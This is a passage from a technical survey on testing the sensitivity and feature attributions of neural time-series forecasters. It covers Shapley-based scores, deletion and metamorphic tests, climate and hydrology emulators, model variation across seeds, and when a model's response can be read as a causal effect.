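Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, apply this to every past value of every series, separately for each horizon. If $E_h(S)$ is the squared error at horizon $h$ when only the values in the set $S$ are real and the rest are at their training means, the score of the value of series $j$ at time $t$ is

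$$\phi_h(t,j) = \text{average over orders of } \big[E_h(S) - E_h(S \cup \{(t,j)\})\big],$$

where $S$ contains the values restored before it. The calculation needs the true outcome, so it can explain a forecast's error only afterwards.

A window of 24 hours and 14 series has 336 values, far too many to try in every order. TempShap samples orders at random and goes through each one forwards and backwards. One order takes 337 runs of the network, and each run gives the errors at all horizons. For a linear forecaster, a single order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values, because the forecaster's squared error contains only terms for single values and pairs of values.

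Averaging the absolute scores over cases and horizons shows which past time steps of a series matter, while averaging them over cases and time steps shows which forecast horizons the series matters for.

### Planted lags

To test these profiles, Zhao and colleagues generated eight series and trained a small LSTM to forecast 24 steps from a window of 24 steps. One series affected the outcome only at steps 8 to 11 of the window, counting the oldest as 0, and another only at steps 16 to 19. TempShap ranked these two series highest and put the centres of their influence at 9.7 and 17.0, close to the true 9.5 and 17.5. In another test, a series' influence shrank by 15 percent with each further forecast step, and the profile by horizon followed this decline.

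A third test compared TempShap with PAX-TS on influences centred at steps 9 and 17, giving each method the same number of runs. Both methods ranked the correct two series highest and placed the first centre at 9.4. TempShap placed the second at 16.4, and PAX-TS placed it at 15.2. All these estimates err towards 11.5, the middle of the window, as would happen if irrelevant time steps received small scores by chance. The difference between the methods is modest, and the test's influences lasted three steps, while a PAX-TS perturbation spans five.

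TempShap's advantage was clearer with redundant inputs. When two series were noisy copies of the same signal (correlation 0.98), removing single values accounted for 50 percent of the pair's joint contribution to accuracy, as in the example with two copies, while TempShap accounted for 104 percent. With a correlation of 0.20, the two methods' results varied too much to tell them apart.

However, Shapley values depend on how the analyst divides the input. When Zhao and colleagues treated each whole series as one input and computed the values exactly, the same pair received 347 percent of its joint contribution. They point out that removing one copy's entire history but not the other's takes the network far outside its training data. Shapley values are guaranteed to add up to the total, but one group can still receive far too much and the others too little.

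### Tests on real forecasters

Zhao and colleagues also trained an LSTM, a Transformer and the linear forecaster DLinear on weather data from Jena, ETTh1 and daily exchange rates. The true importance of each past value is unknown for these datasets, so they used a deletion test. They replaced the past values with their training means in order of ranked importance, a tenth at a time, and gave higher scores to rankings that made accuracy fall sooner. They trained each of the nine combinations of model and dataset three times. TempShap beat PAX-TS in 24 of the 27 runs and beat removing single values in 26.

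The first result reversed when Zhao and colleagues changed the deletion test to replace deleted values with estimates based on the remaining ones. TempShap then beat PAX-TS in only 3 of 27 runs. They leave the reason open, but one likely factor is that the first test favors TempShap by deleting values the same way TempShap does when it computes its scores. TempShap also uses the true outcomes to find values that make the forecast worse, and ranks them to be deleted last. With the signs removed from its scores, TempShap beat PAX-TS in 14 of 27 runs under the first test and 17 under the second, which is little better than even.

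The deletion tests therefore give no general reason to prefer TempShap's rankings to those of PAX-TS. The reversal matters less for TempShap's profiles, because they ignore the signs. Replacing missing values with conditional estimates when computing the scores moved the centre of the profile by at most about one time step in eight of the nine combinations, and by three in the exchange-rate LSTM.

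On real data, most importance profiles over the input window were nearly flat. The forecasters may have used the whole day, but the flatness could also come from dividing credit among hourly values that closely resemble each other. The profiles by horizon were more informative. For each horizon, Zhao and colleagues ranked the series by their importance up to that point and compared this ranking with the one for all 24 steps. On ETTh1, the Transformer's ranking was close to the final one from the first hour. On the Jena weather data, the LSTM's ranking did not settle until hour 16, so testing only the next few hours would have given a different ranking.

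### No response at one horizon

An input that has no effect on the forecast at one horizon may have a large effect at another. If rain in the hills takes three days to reach a gauge downstream, a good forecaster could predict tomorrow's reading without using today's rain, but would need it to predict the reading three days from now.

Small effects can also build up when a model runs on its own output. Suppose a model advances in steps of six hours according to

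$$T_{n+1} = 0.999\,T_n + 0.001\,c .$$

Raising the input $c$ by 1 and keeping it there raises $T$ by 0.001 after one step. After a year, or 1,460 steps, the effect is 0.77, and it eventually reaches 1. Someone who tested only a single step would probably conclude that $c$ is irrelevant.

ACE2-ERA5 is a real model of this type. It is one of the climate emulators, neural networks that imitate the atmosphere, described by Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024) in *ACE2*. It has 450 million parameters, advances six hours at a time and can run for decades on its own output. Its inputs include the global average CO2 concentration. Pantiukhin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators*, found that changing this input barely changed the forecast for a single six-hour step.

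The only longer run reported is for a related model, ACE2-SHiELD. With CO2 fixed from 1979 to 2014, the upward trend in 500-hPa geopotential between 1995 and 2014 fell by about 86 percent, from 32.5 to 4.5 m²/s² per decade, which in height is a fall from about 3.3 to 0.5 metres per decade. Geopotential here measures the height at which air pressure is 500 hectopascals, roughly halfway up the atmosphere by mass. That height rises as the air below warms.

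ACE2-SHiELD clearly responds to CO2 over decades, and ACE2-ERA5 plausibly does too. But Pantiukhin and colleagues caution that the two results differ in model as well as duration, so comparing them cannot show that the effect builds up over time in ACE2-ERA5.

The size of the long-run response also needs careful interpretation. Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2 in global machine learned weather-climate emulators*, report that earlier ACE models respond unphysically to large changes in either CO2 or sea surface temperature alone, because the two were correlated in the training data. These emulators take sea surface temperature as a separate input, so fixing CO2 while the sea continues to warm gives them a combination unlike the training data. Their learned response to CO2 may also include some of the warming that comes from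 the sea.

A better test of the horizon effect would be to run ACE2-ERA5 twice from the same starting point, with two different CO2 concentrations, and record the difference between the runs after six hours, a month, a year and several decades. Watt-Meyer and colleagues report that the emulator simulates about 1,500 years per day, so each 36-year run would take about 35 minutes.

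## Checking sensitivity results against known answers

ACE2-ERA5's tiny six-hour response to CO2 stands out because physicists know from other evidence that CO2 warms the atmosphere. Most sensitivity scores can't be checked against outside evidence in this way. For example, a test may rank wages above import prices in an inflation forecaster, but nobody knows the correct order. The ranking may look sensible only because it matches what the analyst already believed.

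Researchers have therefore used other checks. Some delete the highest-ranked inputs to see whether the output changes much. Others compare a ranking with records the forecaster never received, or change an input in a way whose effect can be predicted from physics.

### Deletion tests

The deletion test on TempShap measured the loss of accuracy. Other versions measure how far the forecast moves, so they need no true outcomes.

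Islam, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Time Series Transformer Models and Sensitivity Analysis of Population Age Groups*, used two versions of the test. If $T$ is the set of top-ranked values, the scores are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = |f(x) - f(x \text{ without } T)|, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = |f(x) - f(x \text{ with only } T)|.$$

A good ranking has a high first score, because deleting its top-ranked values changes the forecast, and a low second score, because those values alone nearly reproduce the original forecast.

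The test is partly circular, because deleting a value is itself a perturbation and the analyst has to choose a replacement. For the linear forecaster that uses the level of input A and the latest change in input B, A ranked first when we added a random walk to the inputs, and B ranked first when we added white noise. If we now "delete" inputs by adding a random walk, disturbing A changes the forecast more, which confirms the first ranking. If we add white noise instead, disturbing B changes it more, which confirms the second. Such a test can show that a ranking predicts the effects of one perturbation, but not that the analyst chose the right perturbation.

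Islam and colleagues' results may contain an example. They tested four methods on forecasters of COVID-19 cases, electricity use and road traffic, and masked inputs with random draws from a normal distribution. Two of the methods also use artificial replacement values, while the other two use real values from the data. Each table cell gives comprehensiveness first and sufficiency second.

| Method | Replacement values | COVID-19 | Electricity | Traffic |
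|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Artificial | 4.91 / 9.53 | 13.4 / 17.0 | 10.8 / 16.3 |
| Occlusion | Artificial | 4.89 / 9.49 | 13.3 / 17.1 | 10.9 / 16.4 |
| Augmented occlusion | Real | 4.18 / 7.96 | 8.27 / 15.3 | 8.39 / 19.4 |
| Permutation | Real | 4.00 / 8.00 | 7.57 / 15.2 | 8.20 / 19.6 |

The methods with artificial values had higher comprehensiveness on all three data sets. This may be because they use the same replacement as the test, or because they produce better rankings. The sufficiency scores do not show which explanation is right, since the methods with real values did better on two data sets and the methods with artificial values did better on the third.

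Repeating the test with a different kind of replacement is a useful precaution, since it reversed the result for TempShap.

### Class-dependent effects

Replacing values can also disturb a model when the values do not matter. The *degradation score* tries to correct for this by comparing two deletion runs, one that starts with the highest-ranked values and one that starts with the lowest-ranked:

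$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(p_i^{\text{lowest first}} - p_i^{\text{highest first}}\big),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that a classifier still gives to its original answer after $i$ replacements. The score lies between −1 and 1, and a ranking no better than random should score about 0.

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, found that the average score can hide large differences between classes. They tested two neural classifiers on four public data sets with several kinds of replacement. For one classifier on the FordA data set, an occlusion ranking had an average score of 0.205 when zeros replaced the deleted values. They also computed an adjusted score, the average minus half the gap between the two class scores, which equals the lower class score when the classes are the same size, as they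 are here. The adjusted score was −0.001, so one class must have scored about 0.41 and the other about zero. The test therefore supported the ranking for half the cases and gave no information about the rest.

Their explanation is that a classifier can learn to associate the replacement value with one class. Suppose a network detects engine faults and treats a flat signal as healthy. Replacing the important part of a faulty recording with zeros changes the network's answer to "healthy". If the recording was already classified as healthy, the answer stays the same, even if the ranking identified exactly the values that the network used.

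*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025), a second study by the same group, compared the deletion test with a known answer. The researchers generated series of 150 time steps of noise and added a pattern, such as a pulse or a sine wave, at a random position. The pattern was either twice as strong or twice as long in class 1 as in class 0. Using four patterns, each with either the strength or the length difference, gave eight data sets. The researchers then checked whether the highest-ranked time steps fell inside the added pattern.

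By this standard, the rankings were better for class 1 in seven of the eight data sets, but by the degradation score they were better for class 0 in six. Within each class and data set, the correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, so a case that did well on one often did badly on the other.

This disagreement does not show which check is at fault. The planted pattern marks where the classes differ in the data, but the network may use only part of it. For example, it could detect a sudden shift in level from the two edges alone. A ranking that marked only the edges would then be correct about the network but score badly against the planted window, a limitation that Baer and colleagues acknowledge. The lags that Zhao and colleagues planted to test TempShap have the same weakness, because the LSTM they trained may not have used all of them. An analyst who writes the model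 as a formula knows exactly which values it uses, but a formula may be easier to explain than a trained network.

Both studies by Baer and colleagues concern classifiers. A forecaster has no classes, and its output usually isn't confined between 0 and 1, so their numbers don't carry over, but the underlying problem does. If an analyst removes rainfall from a river forecaster's inputs by setting it to zero, windows without rain don't change, so the ranking is tested almost entirely on wet periods. Replacing values with their mean has a similar effect, since it barely alters ordinary periods and changes extreme ones a lot. Reporting the results separately for wet and dry periods, or for booms and recessions, would reveal this.

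### The Morris method

Records from outside the model provide a more independent check. An example is a pair of studies that ranked age groups by their influence on forecasts of COVID-19 cases and compared the ranking with the cases recorded in each group. Both used the Morris method. For input $i$ and a step of size $\Delta$, the *elementary effect* is

$$d_i(x) = \frac{f(x_1, \dots, x_i + \Delta, \dots, x_k) - f(x)}{\Delta}.$$

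The standard procedure is:

1. Choose a random starting point within the range of the inputs.
2. Change one input by $\Delta$, run the model and compute the elementary effect.
3. Leave that input at its new value and change the next one. Continue until every input has moved once.
4. Repeat from new starting points, typically 5 to 15 in all, and summarise the effects of each input.

Each run is the baseline for the next, so testing $k$ inputs from $r$ starting points takes only $r(k+1)$ runs. With 13 inputs and 10 starting points, that is 140 runs.

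The effects are usually summarized by their mean $\mu$, their mean absolute value $\mu^*$, and their standard deviation. Positive and negative effects can cancel in $\mu$ but not in $\mu^*$. A large standard deviation shows that the effect depends on the starting point, because the response is curved or the input interacts with others. The standard design varies the inputs independently, so it can make the model extrapolate when the series are correlated.

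### Age groups and recorded COVID-19 cases

In the earlier study, Islam, Davis and colleagues (2023), in *Population Age Group Sensitivity for COVID-19 Infections with Deep Learning*, trained Temporal Fusion Transformers, a type of Transformer forecaster, to predict daily cases in 3,142 US counties. They trained eight networks, one for each age group. Each network received the share of the county's population in its age group, along with vaccination and past cases. They then raised or lowered the share by up to 0.01 everywhere and computed

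$$M_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{C\,T\,\Delta}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[f_{c,t}(x_i + \Delta) - f_{c,t}(x_i)\big],$$

where $C$ is the number of counties, $T$ the number of days and $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation of the share between counties. Multiplying by $\sigma_i$ allows for the fact that some shares vary more than others. The formula adds up signed changes, so it is a version of $\mu$ and not of $\mu^*$, and opposite effects in different counties cancel.

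The next table compares the resulting ranking with the infection rates up to November 2021. The ranking by number of cases comes from the same records.

| Age group | Infection rate | Rank by rate | Rank by number of cases | Morris rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 6.4% | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 5–17 | 11.2% | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| 18–29 | 18.9% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30–39 | 17.2% | 2 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 40–49 | 16.5% | 3 | 4 | 2 |
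| 50–64 | 13.8% | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 65–74 | 10.2% | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 75+ | 11.5% | 5 | 7 | 3.5 |

The rank correlation between the Morris ranking and the infection rates is about 0.90, which would be unlikely by chance even with only eight groups. The ranking's correlation with the number of cases is about 0.65. Islam and colleagues compared their ranking with the rates but concluded that people aged 18 to 49 contributed most to the total number of cases. People aged 50 to 64 had the second most cases.

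There is also no clear reason for the two rankings to agree. The network's sensitivity measures how predicted cases in a county change with its share of young adults, while the infection rate measures how many young adults caught the virus nationwide. Counties with many young adults also tend to be populous and urban, and the networks predicted the number of cases, not cases per person. A network could therefore respond to the share of young adults because a high share indicates a large city. Training a separate network for each age group does not prevent this, since each group's share can also stand in for the shares of the other groups.

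The results were less favourable in the 2024 study, in which Islam and colleagues trained a single FEDformer on all eight age groups. The Morris importances of the age groups ranged only from 4.6 to 5.3 percent of the total, while their shares of recorded cases in the two-week test period ranged from 3 to 25 percent. The importances had a rank correlation of about 0.38 with the number of cases and about 0.52 with infection rates. The day of the month, which should carry little information about infections, had an importance of 5.0 percent, higher than that of five of the eight age groups. This study used $\mu^*$, in which even meaningless responses count as importance, so most of the differences between age groups may be noise.

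Islam and colleagues say that most of their eight methods predicted the age groups' sensitivities with high accuracy. One of their measures was NDCG, which is higher when a ranking puts the groups with the most cases near the top and equals 1 for the correct order. All eight methods scored between 0.96 and 0.99, but a random order would score about 0.82 on these data, and an order with ages 18 to 29 first and the rest random would average 0.93.

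The methods also ranked differently on the two checks. Permutation had the lowest comprehensiveness of the eight methods but the highest NDCG. The Morris method was best on three of the four deletion scores for the COVID-19 forecaster but tied for the lowest NDCG. Neither result is a strong reason to choose one method over another, because the deletion test is partly circular and the case counts do not show what the network actually relies on.

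### Testing the direction of a response

For some input changes, an analyst can work out in advance how the output should change, then check whether it does. Software engineers call this *metamorphic testing*. The tester does not need to know the correct output for any input.

Sometimes the expected change follows from arithmetic. In *Metamorphic Testing of a Deep Learning based Forecaster*, Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues (2019) tested a program that predicts computer outages and includes an LSTM. The LSTM's inputs were rescaled to the range of the training data, so adding 309 to every value in both the training and test data should raise the forecasts by about 309. Shuffling the rows of the test file, dates included, should change nothing, because the program should sort them first. The researchers wrote 19 such rules, which revealed eight unknown problems in a program that had already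 passed ordinary accuracy tests. The rules also caught 29 of the 44 bugs the researchers planted in a similar forecaster.

These rules mostly find programming errors. To test what a network has learned, the analyst needs to know the subject. In *The Rain Check*, Google researchers varied the inputs of a neural rainfall model one at a time, from lowest to highest value, and checked whether, for instance, more lightning led to more predicted rain. This is a weak test because most forecasters should pass it, but a failure is strong evidence of a problem.

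### River models under imposed warming

Hydrologists expect that if the air warms and precipitation stays the same, less water should reach a river over the year because more evaporates, at least where there are no glaciers. In *Assessing the Physical Realism of Deep Learning Hydrologic Model Projections*, Wi and Steinschneider (2022) added up to 4 °C to the temperature inputs of LSTMs that predict river flow. An LSTM trained on 15 Californian watersheds often predicted that annual flow would increase. An LSTM trained on 531 watersheds across the United States made this mistake less often.

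A climate projection must get the size of a response right as well as its direction. In *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, Wi and Steinschneider (2024) tested the size of the response in 212 watersheds around the Great Lakes. Their models receive *potential evapotranspiration* (PET), the amount of water that would evaporate if the supply were unlimited. Hydrologists can estimate PET from temperature alone or from the available energy, including sunlight. The two estimates work about equally well on past data, but the temperature formula greatly exaggerates the rise in PET under warming.

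Wi and Steinschneider warmed the inputs by 4 °C and calculated potential evapotranspiration (PET) with two formulas, one based on temperature and one on energy. In three conventional models built on hydrological processes, the median loss of flow was 17 to 25 percent with the temperature formula and 6 to 9 percent with the energy formula. The LSTM predicted a 20 percent loss with the energy formula. It apparently responded to the warmer air itself and only slightly to the modest rise in PET.

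Because temperature and PET are correlated over the seasons, the LSTM could clearly beat the conventional models on past data whichever of the two it used.

Building physics into the network helped only when it tied evaporation to PET. One variant could not release more water than had fallen as precipitation, but its losses still depended little on how the researchers calculated PET. A variant with both constraints behaved much like the conventional models. More data did not solve the problem, as an LSTM trained on 531 watersheds without PET lost 25 percent.

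Snow can mislead networks in a similar way. According to *Evaluating The Functional Realism Of Deep Learning Rainfall-Runoff Models*, LSTMs in snowy regions treat PET as a driver of flow from melting snow. PET cannot melt snow, but PET and snowmelt both increase as spring becomes sunnier and warmer.

### Model, perturbation or expectation

When a forecaster gives the wrong response, the fault may lie in the model, the perturbation or the expectation. *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models* (Reichert, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of all three. The researchers raised precipitation by 10 percent or temperature by 1 °C in LSTMs and two conventional river models, using only rivers where all the models fitted past flows well. The LSTMs fitted best, but their responses sometimes contradicted the expected pattern. Even the direction of a response could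 depend on the training data, which points to a defect in the model because a river's actual response does not depend on that data.

The perturbation can be at fault if it makes the inputs inconsistent with each other. These LSTMs also receive fixed facts about each river basin, such as its average precipitation and the fraction that falls as snow. Raising daily precipitation by 10 percent without changing the stated average gives the model inputs that no real basin could have. Reichert and colleagues therefore also trained LSTMs without these facts and compared the responses.

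Expectations can also be wrong in less obvious ways. More rain should increase a river's flow overall, but not at every moment. A higher flood wave travels faster, so the peak arrives earlier, and shortly afterwards the flow can be lower than it would have been with less rain. A test that required an increase every day would reject a model that got this right. Warming also affects mountain rivers differently from lowland ones. It should raise the flow of mountain rivers in winter and early spring, when more precipitation falls as rain and snow melts sooner, and reduce it later because less snow remains.

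Reichert and colleagues compare several models to narrow down the cause. If only some of them give the wrong response, those models or their training probably need revision. If all of them give the same wrong response, they may share a flaw, or the experts may have overlooked something. When every model moves in the expected direction but by different amounts, checking only the direction is not enough to choose between them. The comparison is more informative when the models differ in design.

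### Noise and random fields in a weather model

Neural weather models take a map of the whole atmosphere as input, which allows harsher tests. In *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*, Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025) tested NVIDIA's FourCastNetv2, which forecasts 73 weather variables in six-hour steps. They started the model from the atmosphere of 13 September 2018, as Hurricane Florence approached the United States, and added independent noise at every grid point. They ran 30 forecasts of 84 hours at each noise level.

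Adding noise of up to 10 percent of each variable's standard deviation barely changed the accuracy of the predicted track. The errors grew at 20 percent noise and above, but even at 50 percent the storm moved in roughly the right direction. The model made the hurricane too weak at every noise level, including zero, so the noise did not cause this error. Lizerbram and colleagues cite earlier studies that found the same error in other neural weather models.

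Resistance to this kind of noise is less impressive than it sounds because independent errors at neighbouring grid points largely cancel when a network combines them, as white noise did in the linear forecaster that used the level of a series. Averaging over a square of 10 by 10 points reduces noise of 50 percent to 5 percent, and a hurricane covers far more than 100 points. Errors in real weather maps tend to extend over many neighbouring points, so they cancel less.

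Lizerbram and colleagues also tried noise with a nonzero mean, and the forecasts became nonsense within a few steps. They suggest that the shift disrupted the model's rescaling of its inputs. But even the smallest shift, 2 percent of a variable's mean, was much larger than it sounds. For sea-level pressure, it is about 20 hPa across the whole globe, whereas the real global average barely changes because the mass of the atmosphere is nearly constant. The failure is therefore weak evidence of how the model would handle a realistic bias, such as a few badly calibrated instruments.

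In the most extreme test, Lizerbram and colleagues replaced the entire initial atmosphere with random numbers, scaled to match the distribution of each variable. Within 84 hours, FourCastNetv2 turned them into a smooth and plausible map of sea-level pressure, and the errors narrowed and centred near zero. They count this as a form of robustness, but it does not show forecasting skill, since a map of average weather would also have errors centred near zero. It could be a drawback in practice, because a forecaster could not tell from a plausible map that the input was meaningless.

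A better check is whether the output variables are consistent with each other, because this does not require knowing how a random atmosphere should develop. Sea-level pressure is surface pressure adjusted mainly for altitude, so the two should have closely related patterns. In the forecasts from random fields, sea-level pressure became smooth while surface pressure stayed mostly random. Relative humidity formed coherent patterns but included impossible negative values. These were already present in the random input, so the perturbation partly explains them. The mismatch between the two pressures developed during the forecast, so it is stronger evidence of a defect in the model.

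## From one model's reliance to the causes of an outcome

Suppose a sensitivity result has passed checks like these, and the network really does depend on the series. Researchers often go on to conclude that the series drives the outcome. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. Altering the series changes this network's forecast.
2. The change reflects how the network treats real windows, and is not an artefact of the replacement values.
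3. The series makes this network's forecasts more accurate.
4. Other forecasters that predict about as well also rely on the series.
5. They rely on it because it affects the outcome.

Each premise can fail even if those above it hold. An analyst can test premises 1 to 3 on a single trained network with well-chosen perturbations. Testing premise 4 requires other models, and testing premise 5 requires knowledge from outside the network about how the world works.

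### The range of reliance among good models

Fisher and colleagues turn premise 4 into a quantity that an analyst can calculate. They begin with a reference model and collect every model of a chosen type whose expected loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher. They call this collection a *Rashomon set*, after the film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. *Model class reliance* is the range of reliance within the set:

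$$\Big[\min_{f \in \mathcal{R}(\epsilon)} \text{MR}(f),\;\; \max_{f \in \mathcal{R}(\epsilon)} \text{MR}(f)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)$ is the Rashomon set and $\text{MR}(f)$ is model reliance, the ratio of scrambled to intact loss.

The range can be wide even when the tolerance is small. Let the outcome be $a$ plus noise of variance 1. A second input, $b$, does not affect the outcome but has a correlation of 0.9 with $a$, and both inputs have variance 1. The best linear forecaster is $a$ itself, with a mean squared error of 1. If we accept linear forecasters with an error up to 5 percent higher, the set includes these three:

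| Forecaster | Error | Error with $a$ scrambled | Reliance on $a$ | Reliance on $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| $0.5a + 0.5b$ | 1.05 | 1.60 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| $1.5a - 0.5b$ | 1.05 | 5.40 | 5.1 | 1.4 |

Across the whole set of good linear forecasters, reliance on $a$ ranges from about 1.5 to 5.1, where 1 means no reliance. Every forecaster in the set therefore uses $a$, and premise 4 holds for $a$. Reliance on $b$ ranges from about 1 to 1.4, so some of these forecasters use $b$, but a forecaster can be good without it. If two inputs were identical, as in the earlier redundancy example, the range for each would include 1.

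Fisher and colleagues recommend careful attention to an input whose lower limit on reliance is high. If the upper limit is low, an analyst can discard the input with little loss of accuracy, whichever model they use next. An input with a low lower limit may still have a causal effect. For example, interest rates may affect spending even if a good forecaster can get the same information from bond prices.

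They showed how to calculate the range for linear models and some related types, but left neural networks as an open problem because nobody can be sure of finding the best-fitting network. Their statistical guarantees also assume independent cases, and overlapping windows are not independent. An analyst can still search for counterexamples by training networks with a penalty on their reliance on one series. An accurate network that does not use the series refutes premise 4. A failed search is weaker evidence for the premise, since it may have missed such a network.

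### Networks from different random seeds

A more common check is to train the same network several times. A number called the *seed* determines the random weights from which training starts. The smallest example in Wildi and Hadji Misheva (2022), *A Time Series Approach to Explainability for Neural Nets*, is a network with one input and one hidden unit, trained on artificial data in which the outcome is the input plus noise. They trained it from two seeds with one program and once more with their own. The last two rows of the table follow from the published weights, with input and output scaled from 0 to 1.

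| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from input to hidden unit | 5.65 | −4.16 | 1.72 |
| Weight from hidden unit to output | 3.14 | −5.15 | 42.70 |
| Mean squared error | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.890 |
| Output when the input is 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Rise in output as the input goes from 0 to 1 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Wildi and Hadji Misheva conclude that the weights cannot explain the network and examine the relation between inputs and outputs instead. The table supports this, since all three networks respond to the input in much the same way although their weights differ even in sign.

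In larger networks, the responses can differ too. Wildi and Hadji Misheva trained 100 networks, each with 801 weights and biases and a different random start, to predict the next day's bitcoin return from the last six daily returns. They traded on the sign of each forecast. The profits from 2018 to 2021 varied widely between networks, and the networks that did best on the training data were not the ones that did best later. The average over all 100 networks hardly depended on the random starts.

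For each day, they also calculated the slope of every network's forecast with respect to each of the six returns. According to Wildi and Hadji Misheva's 2024 slides on the same work, the average network is roughly

$$\hat y_{t+1} \approx 0.0015 + 0.065\,(x_t + x_{t-1} + \dots + x_{t-5}),$$

which is a constant plus 0.39 times the mean return of the last six days. An analyst who had trained one network might have written at length about why one particular day matters more than the others. Averaged over 100 networks, the six days matter about equally.

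Averaging over networks removes much of the variation caused by their random starting weights, but the analyst has to choose between averaging their scores and averaging their forecasts. Suppose one network computes $s + 0.3z$ and another $s - 0.3z$. Raising $z$ by 1 changes their forecasts by 0.3 and −0.3, so the average absolute response is 0.3. But the average of the two forecasts is $s$, which does not depend on $z$. If users will receive the averaged forecast, the analyst should perturb the inputs and measure how that forecast changes, instead of averaging the scores of the individual networks.

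An ensemble does not correct for coincidences in the data. Wildi and Hadji Misheva propose dividing the mean slope by its standard deviation across networks, as in a statistical test of whether an input matters. That standard deviation measures only how much the slope varies between training runs. If a pattern arose by chance in the four years of training data, all 100 networks could learn it, and the ratio would be high. Retraining on different stretches of the record would be a better test.

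An ensemble also doesn't cover the whole Rashomon set. Networks with the same design and training procedure, like the 15 in the migration study, may rely on the same inputs because of that procedure. For example, a penalty on squared weights pushes every run towards splitting weight evenly between identical inputs.

Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation*, report much larger disagreements. They trained networks to predict credit card defaults in Taiwan, varying the seed and settings such as the number of hidden units. They then explained each network with approximate Shapley values. The latest repayment status was the most important input in 34 percent of the networks and the least important in another 34 percent. Logistic regression, a simpler model, gave stable explanations.

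I would not take these figures as typical of good networks. Every network in this comparison was right in just over 78 percent of cases or more, and accuracies averaged about 78 to 80 percent, but predicting that nobody defaults would be right in 77.9 percent. There is little reason to expect networks that have learned so little to agree. The ranking may also exaggerate the disagreement, because if Kumar and colleagues ranked signed effects, a strongly negative effect would count as least important.

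### A proxy that passes every test

Premise 5 can fail even if every good forecaster relies on the series. For example, a small stream and a large river in neighbouring valleys may never meet but be fed by the same rain. If the stream rises within hours and the river a day later, today's stream level helps to predict tomorrow's river level. The stream is a *proxy*, meaning that it predicts the river only because the two share a cause.

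Let the rain $r$ have mean 0 and variance 1, and let

$$x = r + n, \qquad y = r + e,$$

where $x$ is today's stream level, $y$ is tomorrow's river level, and $n$ and $e$ are independent noise with variance 0.25. If the forecaster receives only the stream level, its best linear forecast is $0.8x$, with a mean squared error of 0.45.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Raise the stream reading by 1 | Forecast rises by 0.8 |
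| Shuffle the stream readings | Error rises from 0.45 to 2.05 |
| Replace the readings with their mean | Error rises from 0.45 to 1.25 |
| Retrain without the stream | Error rises from 0.45 to 1.25 |
| Pump water into the real stream | River does not change |

A better perturbation would not help. In a second landscape, the stream flows into the river and $y = 0.8x + e'$, where $e'$ is independent noise with variance 0.45. If all the variables are normally distributed, the stream and river levels have the same joint distribution in both landscapes. Training would therefore produce the same forecaster, and every perturbation test would give the same result. Yet in the second landscape, pumping enough water into the stream to raise it by 1 would raise the river by 0.8.

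Adding the common cause to the inputs helps if it is measured accurately. With exact rainfall data, the best forecast is $r$, and the forecaster stops using the stream reading. If the rain gauge is as noisy as the stream reading, the best forecast gives each a weight of 0.44, so raising the stream reading still moves the forecast by more than half as much as it did without the gauge.

Life expectancy may be such a proxy in the migration network, since Gaskin and Abel suggest that it stands in for quality of life.

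A forecaster's inputs always come before the outcome, but that order is not reliable evidence that they cause it. The stream rises before the river. People also act on what they expect, so sales of Christmas cards rise before Christmas without causing it.

### When a response can be read as an effect

There are conditions under which a model's response does measure a causal effect. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, begin with the *partial dependence plot*, a standard way of displaying a model's response. To draw it, the analyst sets one input to the same value $v$ in every case, leaves the other inputs alone, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values of $v$:

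$$\text{PD}_j(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f\big(v,\, x_{-j}^{(i)}\big).$$

Zhao and Hastie point out that this has the same form as a formula from causal inference, Pearl's back-door adjustment:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid do(x_j = v)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x_{-j}}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid x_j = v,\, x_{-j}\big]\Big].$$

The left side is the average outcome if somebody sets $x_j$ to $v$ in the world. If $f$ is close to the true average outcome for given inputs, the plot estimates the right side. The two sides are equal if the other inputs meet the *back-door criterion*:

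- None of the other inputs is an effect of $x_j$.
- The other inputs block every path that connects $x_j$ to the outcome through an arrow pointing into $x_j$, such as a path through a common cause.

Zhao and Hastie therefore ask for three things: a model that predicts well, enough knowledge of the subject to draw a diagram of what affects what, and a suitable plot. The data must also contain cases near the combinations of input values the analyst creates, or the model has to extrapolate.

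The stream example fails because rain, a common cause, is missing from the inputs. But adding inputs is not always safer, because holding an input fixed can create a statistical association between two unrelated causes of that input.

Forecasters also tend to violate the requirement about effects, because a window usually contains some of an input's later effects. Suppose a rise in interest rates raises unemployment in the next quarter, and unemployment reduces spending in the quarter after that. A forecaster of spending that receives both series can rely on unemployment alone. Altering the earlier interest rate then doesn't change the forecast, although the rate affects spending. Running the forecaster forward on its own predictions, as in the test of GDP shocks, can recover such indirect effects, but it can't correct for a common cause that is missing from the inputs.

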